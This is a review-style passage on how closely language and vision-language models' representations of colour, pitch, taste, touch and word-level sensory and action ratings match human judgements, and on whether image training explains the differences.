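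Suresh and colleagues suggest that GPT-3 may have no stable core of concepts, because it computes each word's vector from the surrounding text. A simpler explanation is that GPT-3 was bad at using a seven-point scale. The feature lists were built from answers to more than 17,000 simple questions, so individual mistakes matter less. Either way, the choice of task changed GPT-3's apparent similarity to people by far more than the differences between vision-language and text-only models reported above.

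More recent work found greater stability, though within a single task. Xu and colleagues varied the number of worked examples that Llama 3 70B saw before each definition, and compared each resulting space with the one formed after 120 examples. The correlation was 0.80 with one example and 0.97 with 24. They also tested 66 other language models, and the models better at naming an object from its definition had more similar spaces. These results weaken the idea that a language model has no stable concepts. But the models always read definitions, and the researchers always took the vectors from the same point, so the results do not show that pair ratings and odd-one-out choices would now give the same structure.

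## Colour and other perceptual spaces

In the odd-one-out studies, text-only models did worst on colour, but those tests mix colour with everything else people know about an object. A plain patch of colour belongs to no category and has no use, so researchers can test colour knowledge on its own by asking how similar two patches are. Text-only models do better on this test, partly because researchers describe the patches to them in numbers.

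### Colour codes and the colour wheel

The wavelength of light gets steadily shorter from the red end of a rainbow to the violet end. But violet looks rather like red, even though their wavelengths are far apart, so people's similarity judgements arrange colours in a circle, the colour wheel, instead of a straight line.

CIELAB, which Abdou and colleagues used under the name LAB, also covers how light and vivid a colour is. Its three coordinates give a colour's lightness, its position between green and red, and its position between blue and yellow. A distance of 1 or 2 between two colours is roughly the smallest difference people notice under controlled conditions.

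A hex code gives the amounts of red, green and blue light in a colour, each as a two-digit number in base 16, where FF stands for 255. This table lists six vivid colours in colour-wheel order, with the straight-line distance between each colour's three numbers and those of red.

| Colour | Hex code | Red, green, blue | Distance from red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | #FF0000 | 255, 0, 0 | 0 |
| Yellow | #FFFF00 | 255, 255, 0 | 255 |
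| Green | #00FF00 | 0, 255, 0 | 361 |
| Cyan | #00FFFF | 0, 255, 255 | 442 |
| Blue | #0000FF | 0, 0, 255 | 361 |
| Magenta | #FF00FF | 255, 0, 255 | 255 |

The distances rise until cyan, on the opposite side of the wheel, and then fall again. A program that only subtracts numbers could therefore recover the wheel from the codes without any information about what colours look like. Language models can do some of this arithmetic. In *Geometry of Human Perceptual Domains Emerges Transiently in LLM Representations* (2026), a model described #9B081A as dark red or maroon, with 60% red, 3% green and 10% blue. Those percentages are right, but its lightness figure of 12.7% is too low, since the usual formulas give about 32%.

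### Six perceptual domains

Marjieh and colleagues had GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 rate the similarity of colours, sounds and tastes from written descriptions. Each prompt explained the task, gave three pairs with people's ratings, and ended with a new pair. The researchers averaged ten answers per pair and correlated the averages with human data.

For loudness and taste, the human data recorded how often people mistook one item for another. If p_xy is the share of trials on which people took *x* for *y*, the similarity of the two is

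s_xy = √[(p_xy p_yx) / (p_xx p_yy)]

If people identify each of two flavours correctly 60% of the time and mistake each for the other 30% of the time, the flavours have a similarity of 0.3/0.6 = 0.5.

| Domain | Items | Highest correlation with people | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pitch | 25 tones over two octaves | 0.92 | GPT-4 |
| Loudness | 8 tones, from 71.1 to 74.6 decibels | 0.89 | GPT-3.5 |
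| Colour | 14 colours | 0.84 | GPT-4 |
| Consonants | 16 recorded consonants | 0.57 | GPT-4 |
| Taste | 10 flavours, such as salt and quinine | 0.54 | GPT-3.5 |
| Timbre | 12 instruments | 0.42 | GPT-3.5 |

The colour figure is from the published 2024 version; the figure in the 2023 preprint was 0.89. GPT-3.5, which had no image training, scored best in half the domains.

In the three domains with high correlations, a number describes each item. For timbre, the models had only the names of instruments, and a name like "oboe" doesn't describe the sound. The score for consonants was low partly because the human raters agreed less about them. When the researchers split the raters into two groups and compared their averages, the correlation was 0.95 for pitch but only 0.63 for consonants, so GPT-4 was close to the ceiling on both.

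For pitch, the models' ratings reflected more than the difference in frequency. People hear two notes as especially alike when they are an octave apart, meaning that one has twice the frequency of the other. The models' ratings also peaked at the octave, and when the researchers mapped GPT-3's ratings, the notes formed a spiral with one turn per octave. To check whether GPT-4 was looking up each frequency in a remembered table of notes, the researchers shifted every frequency slightly so that none matched an exact note. GPT-4's correlation stayed high, at 0.95. However, a model can learn directly from books on music that notes an octave apart sound alike, without inferring it from how people describe melodies.

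Marjieh and colleagues also checked how much GPT-4's colour ratings depended on the codes. This table gives the correlation between its ratings and people's for four kinds of test input.

| What GPT-4 received | Correlation with people |
|---|---|
| Hex codes | 0.84 |
| Nearest standard colour names | 0.79 |
| Images of the colours | 0.77 |
| Words that people associated with each colour | 0.53 |

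The names contain no numbers, so GPT-4 did not need the codes in the prompt. It could still have recalled the codes, because the names came from a web standard that assigns each one a code. The associated words make recalling the codes harder, so 0.53 is probably a better guide to what GPT-4 could do without numbers.

### Whether images explain GPT-4's gain

Marjieh and colleagues attribute GPT-4's gain to richer training text because its lead over the earlier models was no larger for colour than for pitch. GPT-4 had similar leads for taste (0.16) and consonants (0.14), but none for loudness or timbre.

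The argument counts against a large effect specific to colour, but it can't rule out a small one. GPT-4's lead is measured against the average of the earlier models, which can be misleading. For taste, GPT-3.5 scored highest, and GPT-4 appears to improve only because GPT-3 lowered the average. Hex codes also already encode much of the colour space, which leaves little for image training to add.

The comparison between codes and images changes only the test input, so it cannot show how GPT-4 would have done without training on images. The lower score for images may also be partly an artefact, because a request limit forced the researchers to use one answer per pair instead of an average of ten.

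### Colour names in English and Russian

English speakers use *blue* for both light and dark blue, while Russian speakers call light blue *goluboy* and dark blue *siniy*. To test whether the models' naming also depends on language, Marjieh and colleagues gave them the hex codes of 330 colour chips and a list of 15 colour names, in either English or Russian. They used the adjusted Rand index to compare the answers with those of 103 English speakers and 51 Russian speakers who had seen the colours. This index measures how well two groupings of the same items agree, with 0 for chance agreement and 1 for identical groupings.

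| | English | Russian |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| GPT-4 | 0.59 | 0.54 |

GPT-4's agreement with English speakers was still below the agreement between two separate groups of English speakers, which was about 0.74. It used "turquoise" as the main name for 46 chips, compared with 15 for people. In Russian, it separated the two blues but drew the boundary in a different place than people did. It named 18 chips *siniy* and 33 *goluboy*, compared with 29 and 26 for people.

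Moving from GPT-3 to GPT-3.5, both trained only on text, raised the score by 0.11 in English and 0.15 in Russian. Moving to GPT-4, which was also trained on images, raised it by a further 0.09 and 0.04. GPT-3.5 also separated light from dark blue in Russian, so a model can learn that distinction from text. Memorised links between hex codes and colour names probably contributed. When the researchers replaced the hex codes with CIELAB coordinates, which web pages rarely list beside colour names, GPT-4's naming got worse, although its similarity judgements held up.

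The size of a language model can affect how it names colours even when it takes images as input. *Color Names in Vision-Language Models* (2025) compared four vision-language models of 1 to 14 billion parameters with the same image encoder and training method. Their colour vocabularies shifted noticeably with the size of the language model. This shows that the image encoder alone does not determine which name a model gives a colour, though the shift is not necessarily towards human usage.

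### Matching 93 colours without labels

With only 14 colours, a model can correlate well with people by getting the broad order of the wheel right. Kawakita and colleagues set a harder test with 93 colours, using similarity ratings from 426 people with typical colour vision and 257 with red-green colour blindness. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 rated every pair from hex codes on the same 0 to 7 scale as the people, without seeing example ratings from them. The researchers then used Gromov-Wasserstein alignment, without colour labels, to match the colours in each space to those of people with typical vision. Guessing would match 1.1% of the colours correctly.

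| Compared with people with typical colour vision | Rank correlation | Colours matched |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.77 | 91.4% |
| CIELAB | 0.71 | 4.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.62 | 11.8% |
| Red, green and blue amounts | 0.60 | 5.4% |
| People with red-green colour blindness | 0.57 | 7.5% |

GPT-4 matched 85 of the 93 colours. It cannot simply have calculated distances from the colour codes or converted them to CIELAB, because neither method gives a space that aligns with the human colour space.

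CIELAB may have failed partly because of the rating scale, since the alignment depends on the sizes of distances as well as their order. People who have given one pair of colours a 7 cannot go higher for a pair that differs more, whereas CIELAB distances keep growing. GPT-4 used the same bounded scale as people, which may have given it an advantage over CIELAB. GPT-3.5 also used that scale, so the scale doesn't explain the gap between the two models.

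Image training may not explain that gap either, since GPT-4 was also the more capable model, and Kawakita and colleagues leave open whether its colour structure came from text alone or from text and images. The matching rates also exaggerate the difference, because GPT-3.5 mostly assigned colours to their near neighbours, and even a slightly wrong assignment counts as an error.

GPT-4 produced a similar result when it received patches of colour instead of codes, with a slightly lower matching rate. As in the study by Marjieh and colleagues, seeing the colours during the test did not help. To learn whether image training helped, researchers would have to test a matched pair of models on the 93 colours.

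### Newer models that see the colours

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are now several generations old. *Benchmarking color judgment in multimodal LLMs with CIE-computable ground truth* (Yue, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested eight vision-language models, including the leading commercial ones of April 2026. Each model saw three colour patches and judged whether the first differed more from the second or from the third. GPT-5.4 agreed with the CIELAB-based formula on 22 of 24 trials, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM-4.5V on 21, and four versions of Qwen3-VL on 18 or 19.

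The models did much worse at naming. Even in standard daylight, each gave the expected name to only two or three of eight patches, and nearly all the models missed yellow, purple and brown. The expected names came from a formula that picks the nearest standard colour, not from people. Since nearly all the models missed the same three colours, the formula may be partly responsible for the low scores.

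Familiar pictures can also inflate the scores. In another task, the models estimated the colour temperature of the light on a standard photographic test chart, which is common in training data. When Yue and colleagues replaced the chart's colours with random ones, GPT-5.4's average error rose from 715 to 1,417 kelvins, but Claude Opus 4.7's fell from 978 to 752. None of these scores measures how much image training brings a model closer to people, because all eight models had trained on images and saw the colours, and no people took the test.

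The colour space a network learns also depends on the kind of image training it receives. Igali and Shamoi (2026), in *Beyond Color Geometry*, compared 11 image encoders with a model of human colour categories built from a survey of 2,496 people. In that model, a colour can be partly red and partly dark red. The two networks that matched it best had learned to fill in hidden parts of pictures, without words. Their colour similarities correlated with the human ones at 0.67, compared with 0.44 to 0.56 for CLIP and other encoders trained on captions.

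In ordinary photographs, the caption-trained encoders represented the colour of the main object more accurately than that of the background, while the two networks trained without words represented both about equally well. Captions tend to name objects, so they may teach an encoder more about the red of a strawberry than about red in general. This explanation is tentative because the encoders differed in training data as well as method. The ranking of the networks also depends on which human data they are compared with. Igali and Shamoi cite a 2025 study by Wickramanayaka and Oizumi in which CLIP matched people's similarity judgements more closely than the other 15 networks tested. *Alignment and Refinement*, which compared networks trained with and without language, found that language strengthened existing colour categories but did not create new ones.

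### Colour in the layers of a language model

The work above used language models' answers. In *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models*, Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo (2026) instead examined the vectors inside five text-only models and one vision-language model, PaliGemma2. The inputs were people's descriptions of colours, both plain ("dark green") and fanciful ("garden's darkest night"), in up to ten languages. At every layer, the researchers averaged the vectors over the words of each description and compared the resulting similarities with CIELAB, using a score that is 1 for a perfect match.

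For plain English descriptions, the text-only models' scores peaked at about 0.2 in the first few layers and fell to between 0.02 and 0.10 by the last. Loyola and colleagues suggest that the later layers lose colour structure because predicting the next word does not require it. Peak scores were three to four times as high for descriptions with a basic colour word, such as "bright red", as for those without one, such as "dull teal".

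Shared words, rather than anything the models had learned about colour, could produce much of this pattern. In three of the five models, the peak was usually at layer 0, which contains the vectors for the words before the network has processed them. At that layer, "dark green" and "light green" have similar average vectors because both contain "green".

A model can score low and still contain colour information. A simple classifier trained on one model's vectors sorted colours into warm and cool with 96.7% accuracy. CIELAB's low matching rate also shows that it is an imperfect stand-in for human colour perception, so a model's space could differ from it and still be fairly human-like.

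Descriptions of the same colours in different languages had similar structure in the early layers. This agreement between languages then fell from 0.56 to 0.34 in PaliGemma2 and from 0.60 to 0.30 in Gemma 2 2B, the text-only model on which PaliGemma2 is built. Image training made little difference to this measure, which does not assess agreement with people.

### Choosing a colour for a word

In the board game Hues and Cues, players connect words with colours on a board of 480 squares. In *Human-AI Perceptual Alignment by Playing Hues and Cues*, Alabau-Bosque, Vila-Tomás and colleagues (2026) had 325 people pick the best square for words from a list of 100. They then gave the words and the 480 colours to 162 CLIP-type models and took the colour whose vector was most similar to the word's as each model's answer. CLIP's training should make these models good at matching words to colours.

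The models did well on many concrete things. Like people, they most often chose yellow for a banana, orange for a pumpkin and pink for a pig. For plants, one family of models fell outside the normal range of human answers only 3% of the time, compared with 13% for individual people. This lower rate does not show that the models are more human-like than people, because individual people vary and a model that always gave the average answer would never fall outside the range.

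The models' most common choice for "apple", "toad" and "rage" was the same blue square, though people chose red for "apple" and "rage" and green for "toad". Alabau-Bosque and colleagues think the models default to blue when a word has no clear colour for them, perhaps because skies, water and company websites are common in their training pictures. The models did worse on abstract words and popular culture than on food, animals and plants.

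Models trained on carefully filtered images usually made fewer errors than models trained on huge unfiltered collections, so more images do not necessarily bring a better match. The test included no text-only models, and it used plain squares of colour, which are unlike most captioned photographs, so a model could represent an apple's appearance well and still connect the word "apple" poorly with a flat red square.

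### Photographs of rocks

In *Vision-language models learn the geometry of human perceptual space*, Sanders, Dickson and colleagues (2025) used 360 photographs of 30 types of rock, which people had already rated on properties such as lightness, grain size and shininess. Vision-language models rated the similarity of all 64,620 pairs from 1 to 9. The researchers turned each model's ratings into an eight-dimensional space, rotated it to fit the human one, and checked each property separately. For CLIP and for ResNet-50, an image classifier trained without captions, they used distances between vectors instead of similarity ratings.

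| Property | Qwen2.5-VL 72B | GPT-4o | CLIP | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lightness | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| Shininess | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.71 |
| Grain size | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| Vividness of colour | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.66 |
| Roughness | 0.56 | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| Red or green hue | 0.75 | 0.32 | 0.09 | 0.01 |

Hue was the hardest property for most of the models, even though they were given images of the rocks. GPT-4o's correlation for hue was only 0.32 with eight dimensions, partly because of the method. It rose to 0.80 with ten dimensions, so GPT-4o did use hue in its ratings, but too little for the smaller space to capture it well.

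Larger models generally agreed more closely with people about which types of rock are similar. But all of them had trained on images, and the study did not test a text-only model on written descriptions of the rocks.

Sanders and colleagues also tested whether the spaces could predict how people classify rocks. They used a standard theory in which people compare a new rock with the examples they remember. In its simplest form, the probability that someone assigns rock *i* to category *J* is

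P(*J* | *i*) = Σ exp(−c d_ij), over the examples *j* in *J* / Σ exp(−c d_ij), over all examples

where d_ij is the distance between two rocks in the space and c controls how quickly similarity falls with distance. With GPT-4o's space, the theory explained 89.5% of the variation in people's answers. With the space built from people's own similarity ratings, it explained 83.5%. ResNet-50's space reached 55.0%.

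The researchers suggest that GPT-4o's space is a cleaner version of the human one. Most pairs of rocks had only one or two human ratings, which made the human space noisy. When the researchers added five more properties that people had rated and gave each dimension its own weight in the theory, the gap almost disappeared, at 92.8% for GPT-4o's space and 92.1% for the human one.

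## Word ratings across the senses and bodily action

Colour patches and photographs of rocks mostly test a model's visual knowledge. Word ratings also cover the other senses and the body, because researchers can ask people how strongly they experience the meaning of any word through hearing, taste or bodily action. People and models also both receive only the word, which avoids a problem with the object studies.

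### The Glasgow and Lancaster norms

*The Lancaster Sensorimotor Norms* (Lynott, Connell and colleagues, 2019) gives average ratings, which psychologists call norms, for 39,707 English words, collected from 3,500 people. The ratings run from 0 (not at all) to 5 (greatly) and measure how much people experience each word through sight, hearing, touch, smell, taste and interoception, which is the sense of what is happening inside the body. They also measure how much people experience it by performing an action with the foot or leg, the hand or arm, the mouth or throat, the torso, and the rest of the head. Each average comes from about 18 or 19 people.

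Vision is the highest-rated of the six senses for 74% of the words, and smell for fewer than 1%. "Rainbow", for example, scores 4.68 for vision and 0 for every other sense. The average taste rating is only 0.32, so most words are close together at the bottom of that scale, and their order depends heavily on chance differences between raters.

For *The Glasgow Norms*, Scott, Keitel and colleagues (2018) had 829 people rate 5,553 words on nine more general scales. About 33 people rated each word. The scales include valence (how good or bad the thing is), arousal (how exciting or calming it is), dominance (how much in control the word makes a person feel), concreteness, and imageability (how easily the word calls up a mental picture).

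A word's ratings form a profile, which serves as its position in a concept space. This table gives the sensory profile of "teatime" from the Lancaster norms and from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that takes text, images, audio and video. Both profiles come from *Exploring Multimodal Perception in Large Language Models Through Perceptual Strength Ratings* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2025).

| | Vision | Taste | Hearing | Smell | Touch | Interoception |
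|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 2.71 | 2.67 | 2.0 | 1.81 | 1.29 | 1.29 |
| GPT-4o | 3.6 | 4.4 | 1.8 | 3.8 | 2.9 | 2.2 |

GPT-4o rated smell and touch more than twice as high as people did. The cosine distance between the two profiles (1 minus their cosine) is still only 0.032, because the cosine doesn't depend on the overall level of the ratings. Doubling every GPT-4o rating would leave the distance unchanged. Most of these studies use rank correlations, which don't depend on the overall level either, so a model can score well while rating nearly everything too high.

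### Four models on 18 scales

In the study where they attributed GPT-4's advantage to images, Xu and colleagues compared GPT-3.5 with GPT-4, and Google's text-only PaLM with its image-trained Gemini. They used seven of the Glasgow scales and all 11 Lancaster scales, and took the sensory and action ratings for the 4,442 words that appear in both collections. The models' first answers were that they had no body and could not experience anything, so the researchers asked how much human beings experience each word.

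A model's correlation with the average human rating is hard to judge by itself. GPT-4's lower correlation for arousal (0.64, compared with 0.93 for valence) may reflect disagreement among people, whose arousal ratings in two separate surveys correlate at only 0.62. Xu and colleagues therefore compared each model with individual people. For each scale, they correlated the ratings of pairs of people, then correlated each run of the model with each person. This table gives the number of scales on which they found no reliable evidence that the model's correlations with people were lower than people's correlations with one another.

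| | GPT-3.5 | PaLM | GPT-4 | Gemini | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General scales (7) | 4 | 2 | 7 | 3 | 16 of 28 |
| Senses (6) | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 of 24 |
| Actions (5) | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 of 20 |

GPT-4 was the only model to succeed on any of the senses or actions. It succeeded on four senses, vision, touch, interoception and taste, though pictures supply little direct information about the last two. Gemini was also trained on images but fell short on every sense, including vision.

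The models did worse on the senses and actions than on the general scales, and the difference is probably real. The researchers had 22,730 pairs of people for each general scale but only 105 for each sense and 196 for each kind of action. A shortfall is harder to detect with fewer pairs, so the smaller samples should have helped the models on the sense and action scales. The pattern also held when the researchers controlled for how concrete the words were.

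However, a model can score higher than individual people on this test by giving something like the average answer, as with the colour choices in Hues and Cues. For vision, touch and hand action, GPT-4 agreed with people better than people agreed with one another.

Xu and colleagues also used RSA, treating a word's ratings within each group of scales as its coordinates. For the OpenAI models, the match with people was only about 0.02 lower for the senses than for the general scales, but about 0.21 lower for actions. For the Google models, it was more than 0.2 lower for both the senses and actions, with no reliable difference between the two.

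Xu and colleagues suggest that people write less about how they move, or that knowledge of action depends more on having a body. Researchers also asked people and models about action differently, which may have contributed. The Lancaster raters saw pictures of a body with the relevant part highlighted, but the models read a description because GPT-3.5 and PaLM could not take images. *Psycholinguistic Word Features* (2025), another comparison of language models with both sets of norms, leaves out the body-part ratings for this reason.

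The action question is also unusual. Lynott and colleagues found that the head (apart from the mouth) was the most important body part for 67% of words, including "daydream". GPT-4 did better when Xu and colleagues asked it a more familiar question, how easily people can grasp things. Its ratings correlated with human ones at 0.88, compared with 0.66 for hand and arm action. The grasping ratings cover only objects, which may be easier to rate, but GPT-4 evidently has some knowledge of action that its answers to the Lancaster question do not show.

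### Whether the gains follow vision

To test whether training on images explained the newer models' gains, Xu and colleagues first measured how strongly human ratings on each scale correlate with human ratings for vision, ignoring the sign. The correlation was 0.69 for imageability, 0.62 for concreteness, 0.02 for torso action and 0.01 for taste, with vision itself counted as 1.

They then calculated how much better the image-trained model in each pair matched people on each scale. A rise in correlation from 0.90 to 0.93 is a bigger improvement than one from 0.50 to 0.53, so they converted each correlation *r* before subtracting:

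z = ½ ln[(1 + r) / (1 − r)]

For concreteness ratings, the correlation rose from 0.71 with GPT-3.5 to 0.93 with GPT-4. After Fisher's z-transformation, these values are 0.89 and 1.66, a gain of 0.77. For valence ratings, the correlation rose from 0.90 to 0.93, a gain of 0.19 on the transformed scale.

Finally, they fitted a straight line that predicts the gain on each scale from that scale's association with vision. The line accounted for 70% of the variation in gains (R²) for the OpenAI pair and 26% for the Google pair. For the OpenAI pair, the line predicts a gain about 0.6 larger for concreteness than for taste.

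The grounding view predicts this pattern, but each line is based on only 18 points, which are not independent. The point for vision lies at the far end, so it strongly affects the line. Imageability and concreteness correlate at 0.91 in the Glasgow norms, so including both nearly counts the same evidence twice.

The newer models also differed from the older ones in size, training text and general capability. Xu and colleagues mention that DeepSeek-V3, a large text-only Chinese model, performed about as well as GPT-4. This suggests that a model can reach GPT-4's overall level without images, though the two may not have been equally good on the vision ratings.

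The scales also started from different levels. GPT-3.5's arousal ratings already correlated with people's at 0.64, about as well as two surveys of people agree, and GPT-4 scored the same. For dominance, the correlation rose from 0.62 to 0.63. Neither scale has much to do with vision, and both had little room for improvement. Scales like these make the line steeper, whatever caused the gains on the other scales.

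The comparison with individual people partly allows for this, because it measures each model against how well people agree on that scale. The next table shows how far each model's agreement with people falls short of people's agreement with one another, in standard deviations. A negative number means the model's agreement was higher.

| Scale | Association with vision | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | PaLM | Gemini |
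|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision | 1 | 1.44 | −0.47 | 2.10 | 1.79 |
| Imageability | 0.69 | 1.60 | −0.71 | 2.14 | 0.61 |
| Concreteness | 0.62 | 0.20 | −0.75 | 1.97 | 0.08 |
| Torso action | 0.02 | 1.03 | 0.36 | 1.49 | 1.88 |
| Taste | 0.01 | 2.79 | 0.05 | 5.46 | 5.03 |

Between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the shortfall shrank most for taste, by 2.74, compared with 1.91 for vision. Between PaLM and Gemini, it shrank a good deal for imageability and concreteness but by only 0.31 for vision. This measure is imperfect because the spread of correlations differs between scales. Still, if images were the main cause of the gains, taste should not have improved most in the first pair, nor vision so little in the second.

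Marjieh and colleagues found that GPT-4 gained no more for colour than for pitch, which also counts against images as the main cause. Their results for hearing differ from the word ratings, though, where GPT-4 improved less on hearing than on any other sense. The difference is probably because the pitch task stated the frequency of each tone, while a word like "echo" comes with no number. A more capable model can make better use of a number when it is given one.

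### Larger models and additional senses

Lee and colleagues had four OpenAI models rate 3,611 of the Lancaster words ten times each. For comparison, they repeatedly split the human raters into two groups of ten and correlated the groups' averages.

| | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4 | GPT-4o | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.69 | 0.44 | 0.70 |
| Touch | −0.10 | 0.38 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.76 |
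| Hearing | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Interoception | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| Smell | 0.26 | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Taste | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.47 |

OpenAI does not publish the sizes of these models, but Lee and colleagues infer from prices and outside estimates that GPT-4 and GPT-4o are much larger than the other two. The larger models matched people's ratings better for every sense. For smell and taste, they predicted people's ratings as well as one group of people predicted the other's, although no OpenAI model receives smell or taste input. The human figures for these two senses are low, which makes them the easiest to equal.

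GPT-4o-mini and GPT-3.5 are both relatively small, but only GPT-4o-mini was trained on images. GPT-4o-mini did better than GPT-3.5 on touch and smell, and worse only on vision. The models differ in other ways, so this does not show that images were useless, but any benefit to the vision ratings was too small to see in this comparison.

GPT-4 did better than GPT-4o overall, especially on vision. Both models take images, so the comparison tests the effect of audio, video and other changes rather than image training. GPT-4o was no better than GPT-4 even on hearing.

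The larger models' mistakes suggest that they relied on associations between words. Lee and colleagues examined 315 words on which GPT-4 and GPT-4o differed clearly from people. For nearly two-thirds of these words, the models gave high ratings to several senses, while people favoured one or two. People rated "vineyard" as mainly visual, for example, but the models also gave it high or moderate ratings for smell, taste and touch. The models rated "nostril" high for smell and "clothier" high for touch, presumably because clothiers work with fabric, which people touch.

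Other mistakes seem to come from definitions. The models gave "saline" a high rating for taste because it is salty, while people, who mostly encounter it in hospitals, did not. People rated "wheat" higher for taste than the models did, probably because they thought of bread. Pictures would not obviously correct either mistake.

The way researchers prompt a model can also lower its score. Lee and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini the instructions that the human raters had received. Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, asked the same version of the model about one sense at a time and accepted only a number. Its vision ratings correlated with people's at −0.08, compared with 0.33 in Lee and colleagues' study, though the words being rated also differed.

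Wu and colleagues then trained GPT-4o-mini further on human ratings of 2,358 words, without images. On 1,572 other words, its RSA correlation with human ratings rose from 0.19 to 0.72. The training ratings did not include these test words, so the model probably used information about them from its earlier training and learned from the new ratings how people use the scale. Training on Dutch ratings of the senses even improved its English ratings of bodily action. But training on multiple-choice questions about perception hardly helped, so learning in one format did not transfer well to another.

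### Ratings and free associations

In a rating task, the researcher chooses the property. Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026), in *The Grounding Gap*, also tested which properties models produce when none are specified. They asked 21 models for four properties, situations or associations that came to mind for each of 293 abstract nouns. For "art", a person might think of a painting, a concert or a feeling of awe.

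Another language model sorted the answers into four categories: sensory or bodily experience, emotions and other inner states, social life, and verbal association. The researchers calculated each category's share of the answers for every noun. They then correlated each category's shares with those from people's answers across the nouns, and averaged the four correlations.

The best model, Llama 3.1 70B, reached about 0.37, compared with an estimated 0.97 for two groups of people. In a second experiment with different words and categories, the best score for abstract words was 0.36, compared with 0.91 for people. Correlations for concrete words were higher, between 0.29 and 0.53, but still well below the human level. Larger models did not reliably do better. Gemma 3 scored 0.27 with 4 billion parameters and 0.20 with 27 billion.

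The models produced more verbal associations and fewer emotions than people did. The low correlations mean that models also mention sensations or emotions for different nouns than people do. The difference in overall amounts alone would not lower the correlations, because adding the same amount to a category for every noun leaves the pattern across nouns unchanged.

Part of the gap in the first experiment could come from translation, since the nouns are from a German study. Mistakes in sorting the answers explain little of the gap, because the average correlation changed by only about 0.01 when a person re-sorted the answers of three models.

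Explicit ratings gave a very different result. Chlapanis and colleagues had the same models rate 751 nouns on 14 scales, each worded "I relate this word to" followed by a property such as colour or morality. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored highest, with an average correlation of 0.76. The paper gives the human ceiling as 0.89 in the main text and 0.78 in an appendix. The lower figure fits the paper's estimates for the separate scales, which run from 0.62 to 0.91. It would put the best models almost level with people.

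Size made a large difference to the ratings of sensory properties, but not to the single scale for movement.

| Model | Trained on | Senses | Movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Text | −0.16 | 0.53 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Text | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| Gemma 3 4B | Text and images | −0.09 | 0.49 |
| Gemma 3 27B | Text and images | 0.70 | 0.61 |
| Qwen3 8B | Text | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | Text and images | 0.30 | 0.56 |

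Llama 3.1 was trained only on text, so images cannot explain its improvement on the sensory ratings. The text-only Qwen3 also did far better on these ratings than its image-trained counterpart of the same size. These differences may partly reflect how well each model uses a rating scale. The smaller Llama scored below zero, and a lack of sensory knowledge alone can't easily explain that, because a model that guessed would score about zero.

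Ratings and free associations can disagree because a rating question names the property, so the model only has to judge how well it fits the word. In free association, the model has to choose four answers from everything it connects with the word, so some properties leave no room for others. Suppose a person and a model both rate "holiday" 6 out of 7 for emotion. Asked for four associations, the person says "beach", "relaxed", "family" and "sunburn", and the model says "vacation", "leisure", "break" and "time off". Their ratings match, but one of the person's four associations, "relaxed", describes an emotion and none of the model's do. GPT-3.5 behaved similarly in the odd-one-out task, where it ignored redness until the researchers told it to consider colour.

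The vectors inside Gemma 3 also suggest that models have information they do not use. Chlapanis and colleagues broke the vectors into features, each active for only some inputs. For most of the rating scales, including sensory ones on which the models' own ratings were poor, they found a feature whose activity correlated with human ratings at 0.6 to 0.8. These correlations are probably somewhat too high, because the researchers picked the best match from many candidates.

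The human-like feature lists that Suresh and colleagues got from GPT-3 are not a counterexample. The researchers asked GPT-3 yes-or-no questions about properties, so the lists, like ratings, could include properties that GPT-3 had not produced unprompted.

Whatever its effect on ratings, image training shows little sign of leading the Qwen models to mention sensory properties for the same words as people do. For sensory and bodily properties in free associations to abstract nouns, the correlation with people was 0.34 for both the text-only Qwen3 and the image-trained Qwen3-VL at 4 billion parameters. At 8 billion, it was 0.35 for Qwen3 and 0.31 for Qwen3-VL.

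## Touch and action

A photograph shows a strawberry's colour directly, but it gives only clues to how the strawberry feels. The shine suggests a smooth, moist skin, and the pits around the seeds suggest some roughness. The picture doesn't show how heavy or cold the strawberry is. If image training improves a model's concepts of touch, it should therefore help more with texture than with weight or temperature.

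### What pictures reveal about touch

Gloss and grain are visual clues to texture, and deformation, such as the dent a head leaves in a pillow, is a clue to softness. A model can use these clues without any data from touch. Suppose writers often call towels soft but rarely mention how a bath mat feels. A model trained on captioned photographs could learn that bath mats look like towels and therefore rate "bath mat" as soft. This could bring its touch ratings closer to people's, even though it has only combined a visual resemblance with a word from text.

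Cho, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *RA-Touch*, built a system on this idea. They point out that a leather sofa and a leather jacket look different but feel alike. They had GPT-4o mini write adjectives for how the objects in a large photograph collection would feel, and their system looks up these descriptions to help interpret readings from a touch sensor. The descriptions leave out weight and temperature. GPT-4o mini also received each object's name and a caption, so some of the adjectives may come from what people write about leather rather than from the photograph.

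To use these clues, a model has to recognise a material when its appearance changes. *AppCon-Bench* (Jimenez-Navarro, Serrano and Masia, 2026) tested this by showing people and 12 vision-language models a computer-generated object and asking which of two others was made of the same material. Either the shape or the lighting differed from the first picture. People were right 80.2% of the time, and the best model, Qwen3.8 with 27 billion parameters, was right 77.0% of the time. Qwen3.8 did slightly better than people when the lighting changed (79.9% against 77.3%) but worse when the shape changed (74.1% against 83.1%). An older model, LLaVA-1.6, scored no better than chance with either 7 or 34 billion parameters, so neither image training nor size guarantees this ability.

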